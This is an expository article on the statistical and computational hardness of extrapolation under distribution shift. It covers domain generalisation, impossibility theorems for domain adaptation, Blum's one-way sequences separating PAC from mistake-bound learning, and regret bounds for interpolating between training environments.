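# Computational and statistical hardness of extrapolation under distribution shift

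## What do interpolation, extrapolation and hardness mean?

Distribution shift occurs when a machine-learning system makes predictions on data that differ systematically from the data it learned from. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, mostly assumes that training and test data come from the same source. Under that assumption, a rule that makes few errors on enough training examples will make few errors on new ones. When the source changes, this argument no longer applies and a different one is needed.

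Two obstacles can then keep a learner from finding a good predictor. The training data may not be enough to determine which predictor is right for the new source, or they may be enough, but finding that predictor would take more computing than anyone could supply. Either obstacle can occur without the other, and a remedy for the first, such as more data, may not help with the second.

### Environments, risk and domain generalisation

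Suppose a developer wants to use patients' records to predict whether they have a certain disease, and has records with confirmed diagnoses from a few large hospitals. The record is the input and the diagnosis is the label. A distribution assigns a probability to every combination of record and diagnosis. Each hospital has its own distribution because, for example, one treats more smokers and another treats more children. An environment, or domain, is one of the distributions from which training or test data come. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an expert doctor who has studied a disease at large hospitals must treat a remote population that nobody has studied.

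A loss function assigns each prediction a number that measures how bad it is, and a predictor's risk under a distribution is its expected loss there. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, the risk at a hospital is the share of its patients whom the predictor misdiagnoses. The developer cannot observe this number and has to estimate it from the available records. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), is to pool all the training records and choose the predictor with the lowest average loss on them.

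Domain generalisation is the task of using data from several training environments to learn a predictor that works in an unseen one, but definitions of "works" vary. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, describe the usual formulation as a one-round game in which the learner picks a predictor and an adversary then picks the test environment where that predictor has the highest risk. Dwork and colleagues draw environments at random and require an error below a threshold in nearly all of them. Requiring only a low average error is weaker. If the environments are hospitals, for example, a predictor with an average error of 25 per cent could be perfect at three quarters of them and wrong about every patient at the rest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the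 worst-case version, in which the adversary may pick any possible environment, cannot be solved without restrictions on how the environments may differ, because the training data come from only a finite number of them.

### Four meanings of extrapolation

The literature uses the word extrapolation for at least four situations, and a theorem about one of them need not hold for the others.

Rosenfeld and colleagues define interpolation and extrapolation through weights on environments. If 20 per cent of patients smoke at one hospital and 40 per cent at another, pooling their patients in any proportion gives a mixture with between 20 and 40 per cent smokers. Prediction on such mixtures is interpolation. Extrapolation allows bounded affine combinations, in which the weights still sum to one but can be negative, down to a fixed limit. A weight of 1.5 on the hospital with more smokers and −0.5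 on the other gives a population with 50 per cent smokers. Weights of 5 and −4 give 120 per cent smokers and −20 per cent non-smokers. This is a signed measure, a weighting of outcomes that can be negative in places, rather than a population. A predictor's risk under it is still defined as the same weighted sum of its risks at the two hospitals, and the theory uses that sum.

Other papers define extrapolation for single inputs. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) defines it as predicting the label of an input outside the training support, which is roughly the region where training inputs can occur. A patient aged 95 is such an input if no training record comes from anyone over 80. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) also considers distance, measuring the worst-case error of models that fit perfectly on the support when inputs lie within a given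 distance of it. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) instead defines interpolation as prediction where training data are dense enough. ERM excels in those regions, and its performance often degrades quickly far from them. Interpolation can also mean prediction inside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them. In high-dimensional data most test points fall outside the hull, as *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) notes, so under this definition most predictions are extrapolation even when the distribution has not changed.

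Correlations can also change while every input stays familiar. If a hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable machine, the mark that machine leaves on the image predicts the disease. The mark carries no information about the disease at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone. Dwork and colleagues contrast idiosyncratic patterns like this one with universal laws, which hold on unseen domains. One way to keep only the laws is to look for an invariant set, a set of input variables whose best predictor is the same in every environment.

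Finally, test inputs may be longer than training inputs. A model trained on records of up to ten visits may be tested on a record of a hundred. Every such record lies outside the training support, and the task makes sense only if we expect one rule to govern all lengths.

These definitions can classify the same case differently. The population with 50 per cent smokers lies outside all mixtures of the two hospitals, but it may contain only kinds of patient that the hospitals also have, in which case a definition by support would class it as interpolation. When the terms are applied to whole distributions, interpolation means prediction on distributions within the range of the training ones, such as their mixtures, and extrapolation means prediction outside that range. Machine-learning researchers also use "interpolation" in an unrelated sense, to mean fitting the training data exactly. Rosenfeld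 and colleagues use it this way when they mention neural networks "in the interpolation regime".

### Statistical complexity: how much data

Statistical complexity is the number of examples, environments or rounds that suffices when computing time is unlimited.

The standard model for counting how many examples a learner needs is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. An unknown rule from a known class labels the inputs. For any error ε and failure probability δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule whose error is at most ε, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Agnostic learning drops the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect, so the learner's error need only be within ε of that of the best rule in the class. The number of examples needed depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of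 inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. In the textbook example, given in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020), a straight line in the plane can split three suitably placed points according to all eight labellings, but no four points allow all sixteen, so the dimension is three. With m examples and VC dimension d, the gap between training error and risk shrinks roughly as √(d/m), up to a logarithmic factor.

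In domain generalisation, environments (such as hospitals) may be scarcer than examples (such as patients). Dwork and colleagues asked how many randomly drawn environments a learner needs. They assume that some predictor in the class has an error of at most τ − α in every environment, and require the learner's error to be at most τ in all but a small share of environments. They define the domain shattering dimension as the size of the largest set of environments such that, however the set is divided in two, some predictor has an error below τ − α throughout one part and above τ throughout the other. This dimension determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many environments are necessary and sufficient, and it is at most of order d·log(1/α). A class that is learnable from examples in one environment is therefore also learnable across environments. The theorem does not bound running time,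 because it assumes that the learner can minimise the worst error over the environments it has data from.

In some settings, a learner meets a new environment each round and can revise its predictor each time. Its regret is its total loss over the rounds minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight. Statistical hardness is then the number of rounds the learner needs before its regret per round becomes small.

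### Computational complexity: how many steps

Computational complexity is how running time must grow with the size of the problem. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. Theorists consider such algorithms efficient, unlike those whose running time grows like 2ⁿ. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) defines PAC learning as efficient if the learner's running time is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the dimension of the inputs and the size of the unknown rule.

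Most evidence of hardness comes from reductions. A reduction turns instances of a problem A into instances of a problem B, so that an efficient algorithm for B would yield one for A. If A is hard, B must therefore be hard too. NP is the class of problems whose solutions one can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, which remains an open question. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) caution in *High-Dimensional Statistics* that a realistic distribution of inputs might almost never produce the hard instances. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical instances. Their basic object is the one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. They assume that such functions exist, but nobody has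 proved it.

A different approach needs no such assumption, because it limits the algorithm's access to the data. A statistical query (SQ) algorithm never receives individual examples, only approximate averages. For example, it might request the probability that a patient smokes and has the disease, and receive a value within a tolerance τ of the true one. About 1/τ² examples are enough to simulate one answer, according to *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. Many common methods can be written as SQ algorithms, including gradient descent where approximate gradients suffice. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012) could name only one algorithm that provably has no SQ counterpart, Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. Others have been found since. Maleki and colleagues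 describe a problem of estimating a four-way array of numbers with side length p, where efficient spectral methods need about p² samples and efficient SQ algorithms need at least about p³. An SQ lower bound therefore proves hardness for a large family of algorithms, but only suggests it for the rest.

### When the data leave the answer open

Some failures are due to insufficient information rather than limited computation. In domain adaptation, the learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that these data can be insufficient for learning to predict well on the test distribution, however large both samples are.

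A simple construction places equally spaced points on the interval from 0 to 1 and numbers them. Training inputs are odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and test inputs are even-numbered points. Two labelling rules both assign 0 to every odd point, but one assigns 1 to every even point and the other assigns 0. The rules therefore agree on every possible training example and disagree on every test input. Whatever predictor the learner outputs, its test errors under the two rules add up to 1. So for any learner and any sample sizes, one of the rules makes the learner's test error at least one half with probability at least one half.

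The construction satisfies two conditions that seem helpful but can fail a third. The first is covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes while the labelling rule stays the same. It holds because no point occurs in both distributions, so no point can change its label. The second is that the two distributions are close, because the odd and even points interleave so finely that every interval has a similar probability in training and testing. This is the relevant notion of closeness for a learner that uses threshold rules, which assign 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. The third condition is that some threshold does well on both distributions, and it fails when the even points carry the label 1.

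Requiring such a shared rule without closeness also fails. Let the training inputs cover the whole interval, with label 1 everywhere except between 1 − 3ε and 1 − ε, where the label is 0, and let all the test inputs lie between 1 − ε and 1. If the test label is 1, a cut-off at 1 makes no test errors and misclassifies a share 2ε of the training data. If the test label is 0, a cut-off at 1 − 3ε makes no test errors and misclassifies a share ε of the training data. Interleaving training and test points in the last stretch preserves covariate shift in both cases, and the learner cannot tell the two cases apart. Giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs, a popular remedy, turns total failure into success if the test label is 1 but does the reverse if it is 0. Closeness and a shared good rule together are enough, even for plain ERM, and assuming covariate shift then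 adds nothing.

Overlap between training and test inputs also limits how much a rule's error can grow from training to testing. Suppose no set of inputs is more than w times as probable in testing as in training. This applies to the set of inputs a rule gets wrong, so its test error is at most w times its error on the training distribution. A learner can therefore achieve test error ε by achieving error ε/w on the training distribution. Pagnoni and colleagues conclude from this that a class with an efficient PAC learner stays efficiently learnable under covariate shift, in time polynomial in w.

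Ben-David and Urner's lower bound in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* seems to contradict this, but it assumes less about the labels outside the test region. In the form that Redko and colleagues give, the ratio w is only 2 and the test labels are all 0 or all 1, yet the two samples together must contain at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))·N) examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. For records with 100 yes-or-no entries and ε = δ = 0.1, that is close to 10¹⁵ examples. Ben-David and Urner assume a simple rule on the test inputs only, so the remaining training labels may follow no pattern. Pagnoni and colleagues assume a learnable rule on all inputs, and they show that the instance behind the lower bound is already hard to learn without any shift. Their objection is sound if the class is known to be learnable, but the lower bound still matters when there is no such guarantee about the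 labels outside the test region.

### When the data settle the answer

The standard example of a computational obstacle is parity. Each record consists of n yes-or-no entries, and its label is 1 if the number of yeses among a hidden set of entries is odd, and 0 otherwise. This is not a realistic model of any disease, but it is easy to analyse. If the labels are correct, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can usually recover the hidden set from slightly more than n random examples. The recovered rule then gives the right label under every test distribution.

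SQ algorithms cannot do this because two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so averages give almost no information about which one produced the labels. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) quantifies this argument. A query with tolerance τ correlates noticeably with at most about 1/τ² candidate sets. When the hidden set has a small fixed size k, there are about nᵏ candidates, so T queries can succeed only if T/τ² is at least of order nᵏ. For hidden sets of arbitrary size, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance.

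Noise also makes the problem hard for algorithms with full access to the examples. If some labels are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and researchers believe that learning sparse parities (those with a small hidden set) is computationally hard even at very low noise. With 1,000 entries, a hidden set of 10 and one label in ten wrong, a few hundred examples are enough to identify the true set as the best fit. But comparing all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, at a billion per second, would take about eight million years.

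Noisy parity also becomes undetermined if one entry is always "no" in training and always "yes" in testing, because adding that entry to the hidden set flips every test label without changing any training label. The table lists this case with the others.

| | An efficient algorithm finds a rule that fits the training data | No efficient algorithm is known |
|---|---|---|
| **The training data determine the test labels** | Parity with correct labels | Sparse parity with noisy labels |
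| **The training data leave the test labels open** | The odd and even points of Ben-David and colleagues | Sparse parity with noisy labels and a frozen entry |

Maleki and colleagues divide statistical problems into three regimes, impossible, hard and easy, because running time is irrelevant where no algorithm can succeed. Under distribution shift, it is useful to distinguish the two undetermined cases because a developer can sometimes buy labels from the test environment. For the odd and even points, a single label would be enough to choose between the two rules. For the noisy parity, the learner could use labels to find out whether the frozen entry belongs to the hidden set, but would still have to search for the rest of the set.

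## Can a learner succeed in training and be unable to compute answers beyond it?

No efficient algorithm is known for learning sparse parity with noisy labels, even on the training distribution, so this problem cannot show how much difficulty a change of distribution adds. A better test case would be a class of rules that a learner can learn efficiently from random examples but cannot apply efficiently elsewhere, even though the training data determine the correct answers there too. *Separating Distribution-Free and Mistake-Bound Learning Models over the Boolean Domain* (Blum, 1994) constructs such a class, assuming only that one-way functions exist. Blum had announced the result in a 1990 abstract.

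Blum compared PAC learning with the mistake-bound model, which has no fixed distribution. An adversary presents inputs one at a time, in any order, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the right one. The learner may make only a polynomial number of mistakes and spend polynomial time on each prediction. One can convert any efficient learner for this model into an efficient PAC learner, but Blum's class shows that the reverse does not hold. The adversary forces too many mistakes by a simple kind of distribution shift, presenting each new input just outside the range of the earlier ones.

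### A toy chain: squaring modulo 77

The proof needs a sequence that is easy to compute in only one direction, which repeated squaring illustrates. Starting from 4, repeatedly squaring and keeping the remainder after division by 77 gives 16, then 25 (the remainder of 256), then 9 (the remainder of 625), and then 4 again (the remainder of 81).

Going back from 4 means finding a square root of 4 modulo 77. The four roots are 2, 9, 68 and 75, but only 9 is itself a square modulo 77, so only 9 can precede 4 in the chain. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find it without searching. The right root has the same remainder as 4² when divided by 7, which is 2, and the same remainder as 4³ when divided by 11, which is 9. The only number below 77 with both remainders is 9. Blum, Blum and Shub (1986), in *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator*, studied such chains for any N that is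 the product of two primes of a suitable kind. They proved that anyone who can step backwards efficiently can also factor N efficiently, which cryptographers believe is infeasible on ordinary computers when N is large.

We can turn the chain into a learning problem by labeling each number 1 if the number before it is odd and 0 if that number is even. Then 16 and 25 have label 0, while 9 and 4 have label 1. A learner that has an earlier number in the chain can square repeatedly until it reaches the number in question, then get the label from the number just before it. If it has only the number itself, and perhaps some later ones, it has to work backward to find the previous number.

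With 77 this is no obstacle, because the cycle has only four members, and three squarings take the learner forwards from 4 to 9, the number it was looking for. Real parameters avoid this by making the cycle long, and Blum and colleagues show how to choose primes that do so. For 23 × 47 = 1,081, some starting points give a cycle of 110 numbers, and for large primes of the same type the longest cycles have about N/8 members. If N has 600 digits, a cycle of that length is too long for anyone to complete.

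The toy example has another defect, which matters more for learning. Without the factors of N, the only known way to move forwards is one squaring at a time. Random training examples from a long chain would be so far apart that a learner could not get from one to the next. The known shortcut for long jumps uses a number that lets one factor N, so anyone who can use it to jump forwards can also go back. Blum needed a sequence that allows forward jumps of any length but still makes going back hard to compute.

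### A sequence that allows jumps

His construction starts from a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches k random bits into 2k bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from truly random ones. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A secret seed of k bits is the root of a binary tree. Applying G to a node gives 2k bits. The first k bits become the left child, and the last k become the right child. After k levels the tree has 2ᵏ leaves, numbered from left to right, and the label of a position is the last bit of the leaf with that number.

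The learner receives strings instead of the tree. The string for a given position begins with the position's number in binary. These bits also describe the path from the root (0 for left, 1 for right). Wherever the path turns left, the string also includes the value of the right child it skips. The string never includes the value of any node on the path. Every string not formed this way has label 0.

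*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) gives an example with k = 2 and the seed 10. The generator turns 10 into 0111, so the root's children are 01 and 11. It then turns 01 into 0110 and 11 into 1101, which gives the four leaves. Zeros pad any string that is too short.

| Position | Right children passed by | Full string | Leaf | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 and 10 | 001110 | 01 | 1 |
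| 01 | 11 | 011100 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 01 | 100100 | 11 | 1 |
| 11 | none | 110000 | 01 | 1 |

Suppose a learner has the first string, 001110, and wants the label at position 10. The paths to the two positions split at the root, where the first path turns left and the other turns right. The first string therefore contains the next node on the other path, 11. Applying G to 11 gives 1101. The left half, 11, is the leaf, so the label is 1, and the right half, 01, completes the string at position 10. The same procedure works from any position to any later one, because the earlier path always turns left where the two split. It takes at most on the order of k² applications of G, even if the jump skips a huge number of positions.

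Going backwards is harder, because the string at position 10 contains 01, the right half of G's output, but its label depends on the left half. With two-bit values, one can try all four possible inputs to G and see which gives 01 as the right half. With 100-bit values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to try. Bun (2020) calls Blum's class "one-way sequences" in *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning*.

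### Random training examples make the task easy

A PAC learner for this class needs to keep only one training example, the positive example (a string with label 1) with the lowest position. Given a new string at a later position, it jumps forward from the kept example to compute the genuine string there and its label. If the new string matches the genuine one, the learner predicts that label. Otherwise it predicts 0, as it does for every earlier position. It ignores negative examples because they may not be genuine strings, and a jump from a fake one would produce nonsense.

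If the learner draws m positions uniformly, a fraction of about 1/(m + 1) lies before the lowest of them, so 99 examples leave an error of about 1 per cent. This figure does not depend on uniform sampling. Suppose we draw 100 examples from any distribution, set one aside at random and train on the other 99. The learner can be wrong about the one set aside only if it is the positive example with the lowest position among the 100, which has a chance of at most 1 in 100. Blum also proves that (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, that is 300 examples.

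### Earlier positions reduce the learner to guessing

Now suppose the training strings come from the second half of the sequence and the test strings from the first half. The labelling rule is the same throughout, so this is covariate shift. The learner just described predicts 0 for every test string and is wrong about half the time.

No efficient learner can do noticeably better. Anyone who holds a test string can jump forwards from it and compute every later string and its label. The learner could therefore have produced everything in the training set, however large, from the unlabelled test string alone. Its task is no easier than guessing a string's label from the string itself, and Blum proves that for a random seed no efficient algorithm can do this much better than a coin toss, at any position.

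The proof turns a successful guesser into a test that breaks the generator. It replaces the contents of a string with random bits piece by piece, starting with the values from the top of the tree, until only the last application of G is left. There the label comes from one half of G's output, and the string contains at most the other half. If the output were truly random, the halves would be independent and the string would give the guesser no information about the label. So the guesser's advantage must either shrink at one of the k steps or remain at the last application of G. Either way, the guesser behaves differently on G's output than on random bits, which a pseudorandom generator rules out. If the guesser accepts right labels more often than wrong ones by a margin of 1/Q, the resulting test has a margin of at least 1/(2kQ).

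The adversary in the mistake-bound model can therefore present the sequence in reverse. Suppose an efficient learner made at most M mistakes. It would err on at most a quarter of the first 4M strings, so at some position it would be right with probability at least 3/4, which the proof rules out. Bun extended the argument to learners that need only low regret. Even over a polynomial number of rounds T, no efficient learner can guarantee regret that grows as T^c for any c < 1.

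Letting the learner ask questions does not help either. Blum allowed it to request the label of any string it could write down. A request would help only if the string were a genuine one from an earlier position, and an algorithm that could produce such a string would also break the generator. A labelled example from the test environment would help, because a single positive one would let the learner compute the labels at every later position.

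More training data from positions later than the test inputs does not help Blum's learner, but more data can close some other gaps between what examples determine and what a learner can compute. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, built a class in which each rule reveals, bit by bit, an encoded solution to a logical formula. A few examples identify the formula and hence the rule, but a learner with so few would have to solve the formula itself. With a number of examples proportional to the formula's number of variables, it can read off the solution.

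If 1 per cent of the training strings came from the test distribution, the overlap bound of Pagnoni and colleagues would limit the learner's test error to 100 times its training error. With 9,999 examples, the expected training error is at most 1 in 10,000, so the expected test error would be at most 1 per cent. Their theorem does not cover Blum's shift because the test strings never occur in training.

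### With unlimited time, the data are enough

Ben-David and colleagues' odd and even points also had no overlap, and no amount of computing could have helped there. Blum uses the halving algorithm to show that one-way sequences are different. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives a short analysis of this algorithm. It lists every rule in the class that agrees with all the answers so far and predicts what the majority of them predict. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the listed rules were wrong and are removed. The true rule always stays, so for a class of N rules the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, whatever the order of the inputs.

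Blum's class contains one rule for each seed, or 2ᵏ rules, so the halving algorithm makes at most k mistakes. With strings of 10,100 bits, k is 100. Even if an adversary went backwards through all 2¹⁰⁰ positions, the algorithm would err at most 100 times. But its first prediction requires evaluating about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rules and taking the majority prediction, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion rules per second.

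To compare learners under distribution shift, suppose the test input is chosen at random from the last 10,000 positions and the training data are all the positions after it. By the same bound, majority voting fails on at most 100 of the 10,000 possible tests, so its chance of failure is at most 1 per cent. An efficient learner with the same data fails about half the time.

A wider gap between training and test positions can reintroduce some real ambiguity. If all training strings come from the second half of the sequence, they depend on the seed only through the root's right child, and a generator may give several seeds the same right child. These seeds then produce identical training data, though the additional values in a test string may differ between them. The clean separation between information and computation therefore applies more to repeated short steps backwards than to a single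 long one.

The hardness also depends on the learner receiving the test inputs one by one. If it received a batch of test strings before it had to answer, it could use the earliest to compute the labels of all the others. In *From Batch to Transductive Online Learning*, Kakade and Kalai prove a general result of this kind for learners that see all the inputs, without labels, in advance. Given an efficient PAC-style learner that works with arbitrary labels and always outputs a rule from the class, they construct an efficient online learner whose error rate approaches that of the best rule. Their theorem does not cover Blum's learner, which outputs rules from outside the class.

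### Does it matter that the class is artificial?

This class would not arise outside a proof, and Blum calls it "very non-natural". He reported in 1994 that every natural class with a known efficient PAC learner also had an efficient mistake-bound learner, though the mistake-bound learner was sometimes harder to find. For decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else tests, it was found after the PAC learner. He left open whether any natural class separates the two models. The result is no evidence that a rule for diagnosing patients would be hard to extrapolate, because a cryptographic tree determines the labels in this class but not patients' diagnoses.

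The proof refutes the general claim that a learner which learns efficiently in training can also extrapolate efficiently wherever the data determine the answer. One counterexample is enough, however contrived. Any theorem that guarantees efficient extrapolation must therefore assume something more about the rules or the shift. In the mistake-bound model, every efficient learner succeeds on a share of seeds smaller than one over any polynomial, whereas an NP-hard problem may be hard in only a few cases.

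Later work also shows that stable training algorithms are not exempt from this hardness. Bun gives an efficient learner for one-way sequences that is differentially private, meaning that changing one training example barely affects the distribution of its output. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives one that is replicable, meaning that two runs on fresh samples with the same internal random bits output the same rule with high probability. Both learners are accurate on the training distribution, but earlier positions remain hard for them, as for any other efficient learner.

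Similar gaps may arise with simpler rules if the task changes. *Polynomial-Time Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) considers learners that must generate new valid examples instead of predicting labels, with a limit on their mistakes. Under a standard cryptographic assumption about the RSA cipher, it shows that efficient PAC learning does not guarantee efficient generation. The comparison uses a well-studied family of functions that includes simple "or" statements, such as "the patient smokes or has a fever". Under a different assumption, the paper also gives a family that is easy to generate from but hard to PAC learn.

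## What does it cost to interpolate between environments?

Blum's sequences are hard to extrapolate because of the rule that labels them. Rosenfeld and colleagues study a more ordinary kind of predictor and ask how the difficulty depends on the test environments an adversary may choose. Their learner picks parameters β, and its risk in each training environment is a bowl-shaped function of β. If the adversary may only mix the training environments, a simple, efficient method does about as well as any method can.

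### Mixtures add nothing to a one-shot game

In the one-shot game, the adversary picks the test environment where the learner's predictor has the highest risk. Risk is an average over cases, so the risk on a mixture is the same weighted average of the risks in its components. If a predictor misdiagnoses 10 per cent of patients at one hospital and 30 per cent at another, it misdiagnoses between 10 and 30 per cent of any mixed population. The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the second hospital. Rosenfeld and colleagues state this as their first proposition:

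min over f of (max over all mixtures of the risk of f) = min over f of (max over training environments of the risk of f)

A learner that has prepared for the worst of its training hospitals has therefore prepared for all their mixtures too.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a predictor for this objective. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an efficient algorithm that keeps a weight for each group of data, here each hospital. After each example, it raises the weight of that example's hospital by an amount that grows with the loss, then adjusts the predictor by a step proportional to the weight. For convex losses, the gap between the predictor's worst-case risk and the best achievable shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. A training run takes less than 5 per cent longer than an ordinary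 one.

Group DRO and ERM are more similar than they look from their objectives. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the group DRO solution also minimises the ordinary risk on some fixed mixture of the groups. A developer who knew the mixture weights could reweight the records and run ERM, but finding the weights requires solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. If a neural network can fit every training example perfectly, its worst-group training loss is zero whenever its average training loss is zero, so the same networks minimise both objectives.

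### Risk extrapolation adds a penalty for unequal risks

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) introduces risk extrapolation (REx), a method intended to give robustness to larger shifts than mixtures allow. REx lets the adversary use bounded affine combinations with weights as low as −α.

The adversary's best choice is again simple. With E environments, it gives each of them the minimum weight −α, which leaves 1 + Eα to distribute, and puts all of that on the environment with the highest risk. The learner then faces

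(1 + Eα) × (highest risk) − α × (sum of all the risks).

This is Rosenfeld and colleagues' second proposition. The expression equals the highest risk plus α times the sum of the differences between the highest risk and each of the others. REx therefore penalises a predictor for doing better in some environments than in others.

Krueger and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Green digits belong to the second class 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment. Shape predicts the class with at most 75 per cent accuracy, which is lower than colour's accuracy in training but the same in every environment. If red digits belong to the first class at the same rates as green digits belong to the second, predicting from colour and predicting from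 shape compare as follows.

| | Error in the two training environments | Worst case over mixtures | Worst case with α = 1 | Error in the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge by colour** | 20% and 10% | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| **Judge by shape** | 25% and 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Group DRO selects colour, while REx selects shape for any α above 0.5. Reaching the test environment takes much more extrapolation, with weights of 8 and −7. But a rule with equal risks in both training environments has the same risk under every affine combination of them, however extreme. Krueger and colleagues found it simpler and more stable in practice to penalise the variance of the risks instead. In the experiment, training against mixtures gave 22.3 per cent test accuracy and REx gave 66.1 per cent, though some of the reported results came from settings tuned on the test environment.

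In both versions of the one-shot game, the adversary picks from only E options. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that this does not capture the intuition that extrapolation is fundamentally harder. Subtracting one bowl-shaped function from another can also leave a function with many separate valleys, which matters for computation but isn't apparent from the formula.

### A repeated game measures learning over time

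Rosenfeld and colleagues replace the single round with a sequence of T rounds. Both sides know the training environments and their risk functions Rᵉ(β). In round t:

1. The player chooses parameters βₜ from a convex set B, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.
2. The adversary chooses weights λₜ,ₑ for the environments. For interpolation these are non-negative and sum to one.
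3. The player suffers the loss fₜ(βₜ), where fₜ(β) = Σₑ λₜ,ₑ Rᵉ(β) is the risk on the chosen mixture.

After T rounds, the player's regret is

R_T = Σₜ fₜ(βₜ) − min over β of Σₜ fₜ(β).

The second sum is the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The training environments only define what the adversary may play, so the player starts without having trained on any of them. The adversary first plays each training environment once, so that the player represents a developer who has trained on all of them and now faces a new one.

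Comparing the player with a fixed predictor is essential. If the player only wanted to minimise its total loss against an adversary that always picks the worst environment, every round would repeat the one-shot game, with the same cautious parameters from the player and the same mixture from the adversary. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this is too pessimistic for most applications, where nobody selects the test environment to do harm. If a clinic's patients come from the same population month after month, a sensible developer adapts to that population. Minimising regret encourages this adaptation and allows an occasional bad round as long as the average improves. Rosenfeld and colleagues still recommend the one-shot analysis for safety-critical uses, where a single mistake can be fatal.

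If regret grows more slowly than T, the player's average loss approaches or falls below that of the best fixed predictor. This holds for every sequence of environments, even if the player doesn't know the sequence in advance. If the environments arrive at random, the player eventually does as well as the best predictor for the average environment. If the sequence is so varied that only an invariant predictor does well on it, the player's average loss eventually becomes at least as low as that predictor's.

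However, low regret does not guarantee low loss. If two hospitals label identical records in opposite ways and the adversary alternates between them, every fixed predictor does badly, and a player with almost no regret does about as badly.

### Regret must grow at least logarithmically

The main theorem on interpolation assumes that every environment's risk is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some σ_min > 0 in every direction, and that the curvature never exceeds σ_max. Squared loss with a linear predictor qualifies if the inputs vary in every direction. Under these conditions, the regret after t rounds of optimal play by both sides is greater than

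(g²σ_min / 16σ_max²) × log t.

The constant g measures how strongly the environments conflict. For any β, the adversary can look for the mixture whose risk is steepest there, and g is the smallest that the player can make this steepest slope by choosing β. If one β minimises the risk in every environment, all slopes vanish there, so g is zero and the theorem gives no useful bound. If the environments pull the parameters in different directions, g is large. The number of environments does not enter the bound directly, so a hundred similar hospitals can lead to less regret than two very different ones.

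The proof shows that the adversary can add at least g²σ_min/(16tσ_max²) to the regret in round t. Let β* be the best fixed choice for the previous t − 1 rounds. The player can move away from β* or stay close to it.

If the player moves away from β*, the adversary plays the average of all the earlier environments, which it may do because this average is a mixture of the training environments. The average loss is strongly convex and has its minimum at β*, so the player incurs extra loss that grows with its distance from β*.

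If the player stays close to β*, the adversary picks a mixture whose risk has slope at least g at the player's choice. In most cases, moving the best fixed choice in hindsight downhill from β* by a step proportional to 1/t then lowers the total loss. The step reduces the loss on the new round by order g²/t. It adds less than that to the total loss on the old rounds, which is flat at its minimum, β*, and rises only with the square of the step. In the remaining case, the new risk is already sufficiently lower at β* than at the player's choice, so the best fixed choice need not move.

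These regrets add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which exceeds log t. One more round after t environments therefore adds regret of order 1/t. A developer who has seen ten hospitals should expect about ten times as much worst-case regret on the next one as a developer who has seen a hundred.

### ERM achieves the same rate

The player can match this rate with a strategy called follow-the-leader, which chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far. This is ERM, provided that each past environment counts equally. If one hospital contributed ten times as many records as another, the developer would have to reweight the records so that both hospitals counted equally. Each round requires minimising a sum of bowl-shaped functions. Efficient standard methods exist for this, but according to *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014), exact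 minimisation can require a prohibitive amount of computation.

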